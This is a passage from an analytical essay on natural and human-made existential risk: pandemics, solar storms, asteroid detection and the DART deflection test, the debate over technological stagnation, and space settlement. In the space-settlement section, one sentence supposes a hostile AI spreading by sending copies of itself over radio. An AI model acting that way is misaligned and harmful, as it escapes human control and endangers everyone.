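The weak point of this test is that it uses deaths as a stand-in for collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the kingdoms of Europe survived. A power failure might bring down an economy before many people had died. If natural hazards can cause that kind of collapse much more easily than forecasters assumed, the table understates the danger from them.

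### Three layers of defence

A disaster has to get through several stages before it kills everyone, and civilisation affects each stage differently. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is

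*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of them halves *p*.

Suppose trade and travel make a local disaster ten times as likely to become global, while a large, scattered population makes a global disaster a hundredth as likely to kill everyone. The risk of a global catastrophe then rises tenfold, but the risk of extinction falls to a tenth of what it was. Baum could therefore be right to worry about modern society even if the risk of extinction from natural hazards is very low.

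Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider humanity resilient in some ways, since people live all over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years' food in store. But they warn that growing specialisation and dependence on distant suppliers could slowly weaken this resilience. They also treat the collapse of civilisation as a possible route to extinction, because survivors who never regained advanced technology, or regained a weaker version of it, might die in a later disaster that a technological society could easily have prevented.

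Disasters can also combine. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic there that planes could not use their usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Neither the attack nor the crowding alone would have killed those passengers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, gives a related reason to prevent catastrophes that probably couldn't kill everyone. A civilisation that avoids them keeps the resources and the ability to coordinate that it would need to survive a catastrophe that could.

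### How civilisation protects people

The clearest evidence that civilisation reduces vulnerability comes from ordinary disasters. EM-DAT, the international disaster database, lists about half a million deaths a year from natural disasters in the 1920s, when the world had about two billion people. For the 2010s it lists around 50,000 a year in a population of more than seven billion. The death rate fell by more than 95%.

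A few droughts and famines in China and the Soviet Union caused most of the disaster deaths in the 1920s. War and bad government made them worse, so better technology doesn't explain the whole fall in deaths since then. Cyclones in Bangladesh allow a cleaner comparison. One in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. Cyclone Sidr had stronger winds but killed about 3,400 in 2007, after the country had set up a warning system and built thousands of shelters.

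These successes are mostly in the response layer, and they depend on help from places the disaster missed. After a very large eruption or impact, every country might be short of food at once. World grain stocks usually equal about 30% of a year's use, and China holds around half of them. That is enough for one bad harvest but not for several years of too little sunlight.

Humanity's large population protects it even if a disaster kills almost everyone. If one person in a million survived, about 8,000 people would be left today, but only one from a population of a million foragers. Today's survivors would also be spread across several continents, whereas early *Homo sapiens* lived only in Africa, and a disaster there could have killed them all.

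Civilisation has even delayed one natural danger, the next ice age, by accident. Farming and cities arose during the warm period that followed the last ice age, and *Homo sapiens* has lived through only one earlier such period. Another ice age might end civilisation. Baum cites projections that greenhouse gases will delay it by 30,000 to 500,000 years, though the same gases create the risks of rapid warming.

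### Solar storms

Foragers would have noticed a severe solar storm only as coloured lights in the sky. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged gas, and if it hits Earth's magnetic field, the disturbance drives electric currents through long wires on the ground. In 1859 a storm called the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems, which were then almost the only long wires in the world. A much weaker storm in 1989 cut off power to six million people in Quebec for about nine hours.

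Baum cites three estimates of how often a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event occurs: once in 100, 150 or 500 years. The chance of one in any century is therefore 63%, 49% or 18%. At those rates, our species has lived through roughly 400 to 2,000 such storms. Our survival is no evidence about what the next one would do, because for nearly all of that time people had no technology that a storm could damage.

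Estimates put the cost of a repeat as high as trillions of dollars and the recovery time at up to several years. Existing studies don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but Baum notes that nobody has examined the question directly. Scientists have found signs of more extreme solar storms in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, but few have studied what a storm of that size would do to a modern economy.

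Baum also discusses a proposal that solar storms could trap civilisations in a cycle, destroying each new power grid before people had learned to protect their equipment or live on other planets. This seems unlikely, because engineers would still know how to make the transformers that a storm burned out, and some of the grid would probably survive. The main danger is that an outage lasts long enough for water, food and fuel supplies to fail together.

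A solar storm has a negligible chance of killing everyone directly. In the formula, civilisation has raised *g* from almost nothing, and the size of the risk depends almost entirely on whether *e* and *w* are large.

### Trade routes and false alarms

A small eruption can also do great damage if it happens in the wrong place. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed the airspace of northern Europe, though it threw out about a two-thousandth as much material as the smallest magnitude 8 eruption. Baum cites research that identifies seven places where even a moderate eruption could disrupt the world economy. They include the Strait of Malacca, one of the busiest shipping lanes, and Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge computer chips.

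Food trade is concentrated in a few countries. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine supply more than four-fifths of internationally traded maize. In normal times trade makes famine less likely, because an importer can make up for a failed harvest by buying another country's surplus. This protection fails when the main exporters lose their harvests at the same time or keep their food for their own people.

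No country can withdraw from trade and be safe. *No Place to Hide?* compares how different places would fare in nuclear war, impacts, eruptions, cyberattacks, geomagnetic storms and pandemics, and finds none that is resilient to them all. Australia does well against the widest range, but it still needs trade. An island can keep out a disease by closing its ports, but this may leave it without fuel, medicines or spare parts.

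The most dangerous connection may be between natural events and nuclear weapons. Every few years or decades, a small asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear bomb. The one over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Baum has documented seven cases between 1990 and 2018 in which an incoming object prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar, and officers suspected the Soviet Union of jamming it before an attack.

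None of these events led to war, and a crew that sees a single unexplained flash has good reason to wait for more information. But a flash over a city during a crisis would be harder to dismiss. If it started a nuclear war, hardly anyone would blame the asteroid for the deaths, because without nuclear weapons the explosion would have done little more than break windows.

### Pandemics

Civilisation has changed the danger from disease more than that from any other natural hazard, raising it in some ways and lowering it in others. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record suggests, because the record is biased and the underlying risk has changed over time. Analysts had treated the near absence of such pandemics as a sign that they are rare.

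Part of his argument, as Baum reports it, is that a lethal disease among early humans could have wiped out an isolated group and then died out with no one left to infect, leaving no archaeological trace. Today the same disease could spread by air travel. *COVID-19 and evolutionary medicine* cites an estimate that a gene or a long-established infection would have taken more than 10,000 years to spread from China to South Africa when everyone was a hunter-gatherer. If that is right, our ancestors' survival shows mainly that their diseases spread poorly between distant groups.

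Farming also changed which diseases people had. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, infections before farming tended to be mild and long-lasting, and fast, virulent ones became common only when people settled down. Ancient DNA partly supports this. The oldest remains in one large study, which came from hunter-gatherers, carried hepatitis B, herpes and a stomach bacterium, but no plague (The New York Times, 2025).

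A larger population has more contact with wild animals, which are the source of many new human diseases. Crowded livestock farms may add to the danger, but free-range farming needs much more land, which brings people and livestock closer to wildlife. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge found too little evidence to say which method carries less risk.

Large pandemics are fairly common under modern conditions. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani 2021) uses a global record of epidemics since 1600. According to Michael Penn's summary of the study, the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% over that period. Over a century, those yearly chances work out at 26% and 85%. The summary adds that outbreaks of new diseases may become three times as likely within a few decades.

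Diseases now spread faster than ever, but medicine and science help protect people against them. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Countries began vaccinating people against COVID-19 in 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Scientists can now identify a disease within days, and people who know how it spreads can avoid one another.

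A pandemic could also do its worst damage indirectly. If many workers were ill or afraid to leave home, food deliveries might stop. Baum describes a "double catastrophe" in a future where people cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. If a pandemic halted the spraying, the warming it had suppressed for years would occur quickly, when societies were least able to adapt.

All of these outcomes fall far short of extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that the median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100, but only a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. The worst known case for any large population is the Americas after 1492. Millions of people there survived, even though by one estimate new diseases, combined with war, forced labour and famine,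 killed about 90% of the population within roughly a century.

Human transport can turn a local disease into a cause of extinction. Trade in live animals has helped to spread a skin fungus around the world, and the fungus has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibians in the past 50 years. Many of these species lived in a single small area, and unlike humans, they could not close borders or make vaccines.

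### Whether such a disease would still be natural

The survival bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they can't rule out a claim that natural disease now has a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. But they can be used to calculate how much modern conditions must have raised the risk if the claim is true. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide one in 1,000 by their bounds and find that human activity would have to have multiplied the risk by at least 14 using the loosest bound, or at least 870 using the tightest. The middle row of the table gives the same calculation for the bound of one in 87,000.

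| Bound on natural risk, per year | Smallest increase needed | Part of the risk that would vanish without modern conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 14 times | 93% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 87 times | 98.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870 times | 99.9% |

The real increase would have to be even larger, because each bound covers the risk from all natural hazards combined, and disease can account for only part of that risk.

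An infection can now make in a day a journey that once took 10,000 years, so a 14-fold increase in risk isn't absurd. Humanity's survival since ships began to link the continents about 500 years ago doesn't rule it out either, because the chance of lasting that long at a risk of one in 1,000 a year is about 60%. But this reasoning covers only the faster spread of disease, and medicine and a population of eight billion lower the risk. An annual risk of one in 1,000 also amounts to 9.5% per century, nearly a thousand times Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, and no known human disease has come close to killing everyone it could reach.

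If the claim were true, the virus would still be natural in origin, but most of the risk would come from human activity. Without modern travel the risk would fall by at least 93%, and without the virus it would fall by 100%. These figures add up to more than 100% because most of the risk depends on both causes.

Baum concludes that it may be best to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risks. This makes practical sense because stronger power grids and local food supplies would help against both. But dropping the distinction would lose information, because the fossil record limits how often a hazard can have killed off a species in the past, but not how much vulnerability people have added since. It is more useful to call the hazard natural and the extra vulnerability human-made. An assessment of whether technology has raised the total risk should then count the whole increase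 against technology, and vaccines and storm shelters in its favour.

### How earlier societies recovered

The value of *w* depends on whether societies recover, and archaeologists have some evidence on this. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population, assuming that more people leave more charcoal, bone and other remains. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region and counted a downturn whenever the amount of remains fell clearly below it.

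They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Only 29 lasted longer than 500 years. By the end of a downturn, about 40% of the populations had returned to at least 90% of their earlier level, but most had not fully recovered, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. Drought was the most common environmental cause, but the cause of 65 downturns was unclear.

Farmers and herders went through downturns more often than most other groups, but populations with more frequent downturns withstood them better and recovered more fully. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated crises taught people how to cope, for instance by strengthening the networks through which they shared knowledge. If they are right, farming made societies more prone to downturns but also more resilient to them.

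That second finding is less secure than it looks because of how the study measures frequency. It divides a downturn's place in the region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years but only 10 if it lasted 500, although the region had been through four earlier downturns in either case. Short downturns are likely to be mild, so some of the link between frequency and resilience may come from how frequency is calculated. The sample also leaves out regions where earlier studies had found no downturn.

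The lengths matter more to *w* than the link does. A century is a short delay in the history of a species, though a very long time for the people living through it. But the radiocarbon record measures only how many people there were, not whether they kept their writing, cities or skills.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, looks instead at states and empires, drawing on the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that most large states rested on domination, that inequality made them fragile, and that many ordinary people were better off when these states fell. For example, people grew taller after the Roman Empire collapsed in the west.

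Other historians see this period very differently. Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in 2005 that the end of Roman rule was a disaster for ordinary comfort, because good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins disappeared from much of the west, and cattle became smaller. Height is also an uncertain guide to welfare after a collapse, because it leaves out the harm to those who died. If famine or plague kills much of the population, the survivors have more land each, and their children may eat better and grow taller.

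Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to be so mild. Most people under the old empires could grow their own food, but few city dwellers today can. Earlier collapses were also regional, so crops, animals and knowledge survived in neighbouring regions, and they happened before nuclear weapons existed. These differences are reasons to put *w* higher than the ancient record alone would suggest, though books and digital copies now preserve far more knowledge in far more places than Roman libraries did.

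Baum imagines a future in which nobody farms for subsistence, so no one could survive without the economy. Economic collapse could then lead directly to extinction. The world is still far from that point, with roughly 500 million small farms, many of which feed the families that work them.

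## Which risks only technology can remove

Power grids and world trade make some natural hazards more dangerous, but people without telescopes could do nothing about an approaching asteroid. Bostrom claimed in 2002 that humanity's chances without technology would be nil, but that depends on what he counts as a catastrophe. A separate, physical argument is that some natural hazards would eventually kill everyone, and only an advanced society could stop them.

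### Stagnation as a catastrophe

In his list of crunches, Bostrom describes "technological arrest" in one sentence, as the possibility that the step to a "posthuman" world, where people have abilities far beyond ours, might be so difficult that we never manage it. By the end of the paper he uses the term for any failure to develop technological civilisation, which makes his claim true by definition.

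In his 2013 paper, Bostrom replaced crunches with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A mature civilisation has economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could miss that level by collapsing and never recovering, by levelling off below it, or by collapsing and rebuilding for ever. He thinks a permanent collapse would need a special explanation, and an endless cycle an even odder one, because its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone.

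Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to settle space with self-copying probes and build superintelligent minds. By his standard, a world that cured cancer and ended poverty but then made no further progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

His reason is the number of lives at stake. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He estimates that our descendants would live at least 10³⁴ years in total, or about 10³² such lives, if they spread through the reachable universe. Staying on Earth would achieve only one part in 10¹⁶ of that, which on this scale is hardly better than extinction tomorrow.

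Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to this result. They imagine people living sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, and point out that Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would see the two as morally equivalent. They also argue that the definition comes from an unusual set of values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the respondents were men.

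These surveys are only indirect evidence because they didn't include the billion-year example. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view can be right. Bostrom partly answers his critics by saying that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. But he also calls stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, and his critics reject that judgement.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the definition of existential risk to two moral views. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, so a future with more happy people is better. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. They argue that much of the risk this century comes from the technologies these goals require. Gene editing, for example, might slow ageing, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen.

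In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up research that is too dangerous. For a transhumanist, giving it up permanently could be an existential catastrophe. People who don't share transhumanist goals can judge the proposal by whether it would make them safer.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the futures still open to it. The hunter-gatherers of 50,000 years ago had no advanced technology, but they had lost no potential, since their descendants went on to develop that technology. A society that puts technology off keeps its potential until something removes the option, such as a permanent worldwide ban or an asteroid. On Ord's definition, Bostrom's "nil" is therefore no longer automatically true, and depends on the further claim that a society without technology would eventually meet something it couldn't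 survive. Someone who counts only extinction needs the same claim, so the physical argument matters on either view.

### Finding the asteroids

Lord Byron is supposed to have wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Scientists took much longer to accept the danger. According to Beard and Torres, the rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in 1990 finally convinced most of them that global catastrophes had happened.

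When Bostrom wrote in 2002, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous objects. They have now found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of them and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. Spacewatch (2026) gives the same share and adds that none of those found is a current threat.

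The search for smaller asteroids is less complete. NASA lists 11,373 that are more than 140 metres across and expects that another 14,000 remain to be found, which would mean astronomers have found 45% of them. In February 2026 an agency official put the share at about 40%, according to The Washington Times (2026). *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroid population, estimates a total of about 20,000, which would raise the share to 57%. An asteroid of this size could destroy a city but could not cause human extinction.

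An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 0.02% chance per century. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and shown that they will miss, and the other 5% account for no more than 5% of the original risk, the chance for the coming century falls to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Most such impacts would leave survivors, so the risk of extinction is lower still.

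Astronomers achieved this twentyfold reduction by searching for asteroids, without moving any. They have checked most of the asteroids that could pose this threat and found none on course to hit Earth. The search improved safety only because they might have found one and would then have had decades to respond.

Comet impacts are harder to rule out. Many comets spend nearly all their time in the outer solar system, too far away to see, so astronomers might have only a year or so of warning.

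The protection also depends on paying for equipment. NASA's next asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor, will look for heat instead of reflected sunlight. It aims, within 10 to 12 years of operation, to find the 140-metre asteroids that Congress told the agency to look for. Its budget has grown from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its planned launch has slipped from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

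Radar measures orbits especially well. In 2021 it helped rule out the last possible impacts by Apophis, an asteroid that astronomers had thought might hit Earth in 2068. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) credits the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico with observing 802 near-Earth asteroids, more than any other radar, but a cable failure stopped its work in 2020. The next most productive radar, at Goldstone in California, was under maintenance when the newsletter came out.

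### Moving one

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair made a good target because telescopes could time the smaller asteroid's orbit and so detect even a tiny change in its speed.

Before the DART spacecraft hit it, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. If the asteroid had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit would have shortened by about 7 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, report a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. The crash threw a large amount of rock into space, and the recoil pushed the asteroid much harder than the spacecraft had.

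The size of this extra push is less certain. Researchers describe it with a factor called β:

β = momentum the asteroid gained / momentum the spacecraft brought

When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, β is the asteroid's change in momentum divided by the spacecraft's momentum. It would be 1 if the impact threw no rock into space, and escaping rock raises it by pushing the asteroid further. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng et al., 2023) found that the impact changed the asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second. Calculating β also requires the asteroid's mass, which nobody knew, but for plausible densities β is between 2.2 and 4.9.

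The crash also changed the path of both asteroids around the Sun. The pair's speed changed by about 11.7 thousandths of a millimetre per second, according to *NASA's asteroid-smashing spacecraft managed to alter target space rocks' orbit*.

Small pushes work if they come early enough. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to go around the Sun, so it drifts away from its old position at roughly three times the change in speed. For a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos, the time needed to drift by the radius of the Earth is

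6,371 km / (3 × 2.7 mm/s) ≈ 25 years

Larger asteroids are much harder to move, because doubling the width multiplies the mass by eight. The table shows how one DART impact would affect them, assuming the same density and the same extra push from the rock it throws off.

| Width of asteroid | Mass compared with Dimorphos | Time to drift by Earth's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 1 | 25 years |
| 1 km | 290 | 7,000 years |
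| 5 km | 36,000 | 900,000 years |
| 10 km | 290,000 | 7 million years |

DART therefore tested a defence against asteroids that could destroy a city. Bostrom thought an asteroid would probably need to be 3 to 10 km wide to wipe out humanity, and stopping one with this method would take tens of thousands of DARTs or an extremely long warning. Heavier and faster spacecraft would work better, but the usual proposal for large asteroids is a nuclear explosion, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Nobody has tried that on an asteroid. No spacecraft is ready to repeat even what DART did, and The Washington Times reports that humanity currently has no way to deflect the city-destroying asteroids it hasn't yet found.

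The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has now inspected the damage, and its team presented the first results on 25 November 2026. DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater the size of a sports stadium and left the asteroid tumbling, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). The boulder fields elsewhere on the surface look unchanged. Hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting Dimorphos and its larger companion, Didymos, which surprised the team and will make it riskier for Hera to fly closer.

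Hera will spend six months there. Its most useful result for planetary defence may be the mass of Dimorphos, which would narrow the range for β. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) adds that two small satellites will study the asteroid's interior and gravity before landing on it. One crash can't show how other asteroids would respond. A more solid asteroid might throw out less rock and get a weaker push, while a looser one might break into pieces still heading for Earth.

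### Eruptions and the brightening Sun

Nobody has tested anything comparable for very large eruptions. In 2017 Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described a plan to drill around the magma chamber beneath Yellowstone and pump water through the hot rock to carry heat away. Cooling the whole chamber would take thousands of years, and drilling in the wrong place might set off an eruption.

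Preparing for the loss of food is more practical. The emergency foods that could help people through a nuclear winter would also help after an eruption or an impact, and some need little advanced technology. Technology might save billions of lives after the next very large eruption, but our ancestors survived about a dozen such eruptions with stone tools.

The Sun is the clearest case of a danger that people could escape only with advanced technology, unlike vacuum collapse, which no technology could help them escape. As the Sun's core turns hydrogen into helium, it contracts and heats up, which speeds up fusion and makes the Sun roughly 10% brighter every billion years. As Earth warms, its air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, until eventually the oceans evaporate. Bostrom estimates that the planet has about a billion years left, and other estimates range from a few hundred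 million to nearly two billion.

As the Sun brightens, people could shade Earth, leave it or move it. *Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes a way to move it. A body about 100 km wide would fly close to Earth once every 6,000 years on average, and each pass would pull the planet slightly further from the Sun. After about a million passes, Earth would be far enough away to stay habitable for billions of years longer. A mistake could make the body hit Earth, and it would be several times as wide as the object that killed the dinosaurs.

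The physical argument therefore implies that we need different amounts of technology at different times. A society that kept roughly our present abilities and added a reliable way to move large asteroids could deal with impacts for as long as it lasted. Bostrom would still class it as stagnant, but if only extinction counts, it would need no further progress until the Sun became a threat.

### How long humanity could wait

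The survival bounds limit how much natural risk humanity would face by delaying these protections. The table shows the chance that natural hazards would end humanity during a delay, under two of the bounds.

| Length of delay | At 1 in 870,000 a year | At 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100,000 years | 11% | 68% |
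| 1 million years | 68% | 99.999% |

A thousand years of waiting adds about 0.1% at the tighter bound, which is also close to the figure for the best guess of one in a million a year. Over a billion years, even the tighter bound leaves a chance of survival of

e^(−1,000,000,000 / 870,000) ≈ 1 in 10⁴⁹⁹

That number looks too precise for an estimate based on an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower. But for humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the natural risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion a year. Major mass extinctions alone have occurred every 108 million years on average. If nine more occurred and each had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be under 3%, and the Sun would then kill any survivors.

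The physical argument is sound for someone who wants humanity to last as long as it can, but it has no deadline that matters to anyone now alive. It supports having the technology eventually, yet gives almost no reason to develop dangerous technologies this century instead of the next. It may give a reason to wait if waiting would make them safer.

How much a thousand-year delay would have to reduce human-made risk to be worthwhile depends on whose estimate of that risk one accepts. Ord puts it at about one in six over the next century. Reducing that by just 1% of its value would outweigh the 0.11% natural risk during the delay. The superforecasters put human-made extinction risk at 0.46% by 2100, so the delay would have to remove about a quarter of it. Under the looser bound, natural risk during the delay would be 1.1%, which is more than their whole estimate, so the delay could not lower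 the total risk.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions. This calculation compares the value of an earlier start with that of a safer one, but leaves out the risk of extinction during the delay. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a one in 100,000 chance of surviving 10 million years. The longest delay that adds no more than one percentage point of natural risk is about 8,700 years, which is still longer than recorded history.

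These sums include only the natural hazards people would face while they wait. A society that stopped at today's level of technology would also keep its nuclear weapons, and the danger from them would last as long as the delay.

Delay also harms people who die before the technology arrives. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, even a smooth arrival at the posthuman world in eighty years would come too late for most of them. By that standard, waiting is itself an existential risk. He left open whether the standard was right. Someone who accepts it has a reason to hurry that depends on ordinary human lifespans rather than on asteroids or the Sun.

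### Turning an asteroid towards Earth

Technology that protects against asteroids can also create a new danger. In the early 1990s, some American weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, wanted to develop nuclear explosives to use against asteroids. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro replied in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They thought misuse might well be more likely than a natural impact, and preferred to search for asteroids first and develop the means of moving them only after finding one that needed to be moved.

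Someone who wanted to cause an asteroid impact would have many more candidates than someone who only had to prevent one, because asteroids miss Earth far more often than they hit it. The number that pass within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so roughly 3,600 asteroids come closer than the Moon for each one that hits, or somewhat fewer because Earth's gravity pulls some in. By that ratio, an asteroid at least a kilometre wide should come closer than the Moon every 150 years or so.

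There are good reasons to doubt that a country would use asteroid deflection technology as a weapon. An asteroid can be pushed in almost any direction to make it miss Earth, but hitting Earth would require steering it over years of flight toward a target 13,000 km wide, while other countries watched through telescopes and perhaps pushed it back. For a government at war, nuclear missiles would be faster, more accurate and less likely to kill its own citizens.

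These replies best address the threat from a government with something to gain. They are weaker for a group that wanted to kill everyone, though such a group would need a space programme. They are also weaker for accidents, such as a mining company making a mistake while moving an asteroid closer to Earth. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

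He could easily be right, because the natural risk is now so small. An asteroid at least 5 km wide hits about once every 6 million years, a chance of one in 60,000 per century. If surveys have ruled out at least 95% of these, as they have for kilometre-wide asteroids in general, the remaining chance is less than one in a million per century. A permanent fleet of nuclear deflectors would protect against that remaining risk, but it would do more harm than good if the chance of catastrophic misuse were any higher, and nobody can show that it would be lower.

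DART itself raises much less concern. It would need 900,000 years to shift a 5 km asteroid by the radius of the Earth, which is too slow for either attack or defence. The methods that could save humanity from the largest asteroids could also turn those asteroids into weapons.

The best argument for building such methods early is that a large comet could give only a year of warning. Sagan and Ostro's policy would leave very little time to respond to it. But such comets are rare even compared with other large impactors, and governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance who would act and under whose control. They could do this without keeping the explosives in orbit.

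### Whether to settle other planets

If people lived on several planets, no asteroid or volcano could kill them all. The political scientist Daniel Deudney nevertheless argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make human extinction more likely. Rockets have already made nuclear war more dangerous, because they can carry warheads to the other side of the world in half an hour. Settlers who worked among the asteroids would learn to move them, and could bombard Earth. He also expects settlements to be prone to tyranny, because whoever runs the air supply would have power over everyone living there. He fears that settlers would eventually become so different from people on Earth that neither group would care about the other's survival.

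Torres made a related case in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), arguing that no single government could keep the peace over great distances and that each society would have reason to fear a first strike from the others.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), Ćirković answered that staying on Earth guarantees eventual extinction, so the dangers of leaving have to be compared with a certain loss.

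A settlement on Mars would lower the risk of extinction only if it removed more risk than it created. Suppose the risk is 1% per century if everyone stays on Earth, and half of that comes from dangers that would also destroy the settlement. A self-sufficient settlement would then reduce the total to about 0.5%. But if the settlement also created a 0.5% chance per century of a war that killed everyone on both planets, the total would return to about 1%.

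The best guess is that natural hazards carry an existential risk of 0.01% per century, so escaping them entirely would reduce the risk by no more than that. Almost all the near-term benefit of settling other planets would have to come from surviving human-made disasters, and some of these could spread between planets. A months-long journey might act as a quarantine against an engineered disease, but it would help less against a hostile AI, which could send copies of itself by radio.

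A shelter on Earth would be a cheaper safeguard than a settlement on Mars. Even after the impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth had breathable air, liquid water and a magnetic field, all of which the surface of Mars lacks. A well-stocked refuge underground or on a remote island would protect a small population from many of the same disasters without giving anyone a reason to learn how to aim asteroids.

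Deudney's objections and Ćirković's reply concern different periods. Deudney describes dangers that could arise within a few centuries of the first large settlements, while the loss Ćirković wants to avoid becomes certain only over hundreds of millions of years. If people spent the next 10,000 years working out how to govern several worlds without war, they would use one hundred-thousandth of the time they are likely to have before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and would face a risk of about 1% from natural hazards.

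## What growth models say about speeding up or slowing down

Economists have built models that weigh the danger of living longer with today's weapons against the danger of new inventions. They disagree about whether faster technological growth makes survival more likely, mainly because they make different assumptions about how technology creates risk.

### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk continues as long as the world stays in a given condition. Transition risk comes from moving from one technological condition to another. The possibility that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere was a transition risk, and the nuclear arsenals built afterward pose a state risk.

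Suppose humanity must spend 200 years at a stage where its weapons carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, after which better defences remove the danger. Its chance of surviving the stage is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 100 years and the chance would be 90%. If technology stopped during the stage, the danger would never end, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

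Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten inventions, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone when people first try it. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98¹⁰, which is also 82%, whether they arrive over ten years or a thousand. But if haste makes people careless and doubles each risk to 4%, the chance of survival falls to 66%. In this case, stopping avoids the risk from every invention not yet tried.

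### Crossing the dangerous stage faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, generalise the first example. They write *A* for the overall level of technology and δ(*A*) for the hazard rate at that level. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative risk. Instead of adding up the hazard rate year by year, they add it up over levels of technology:

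*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / Ȧ d*A*

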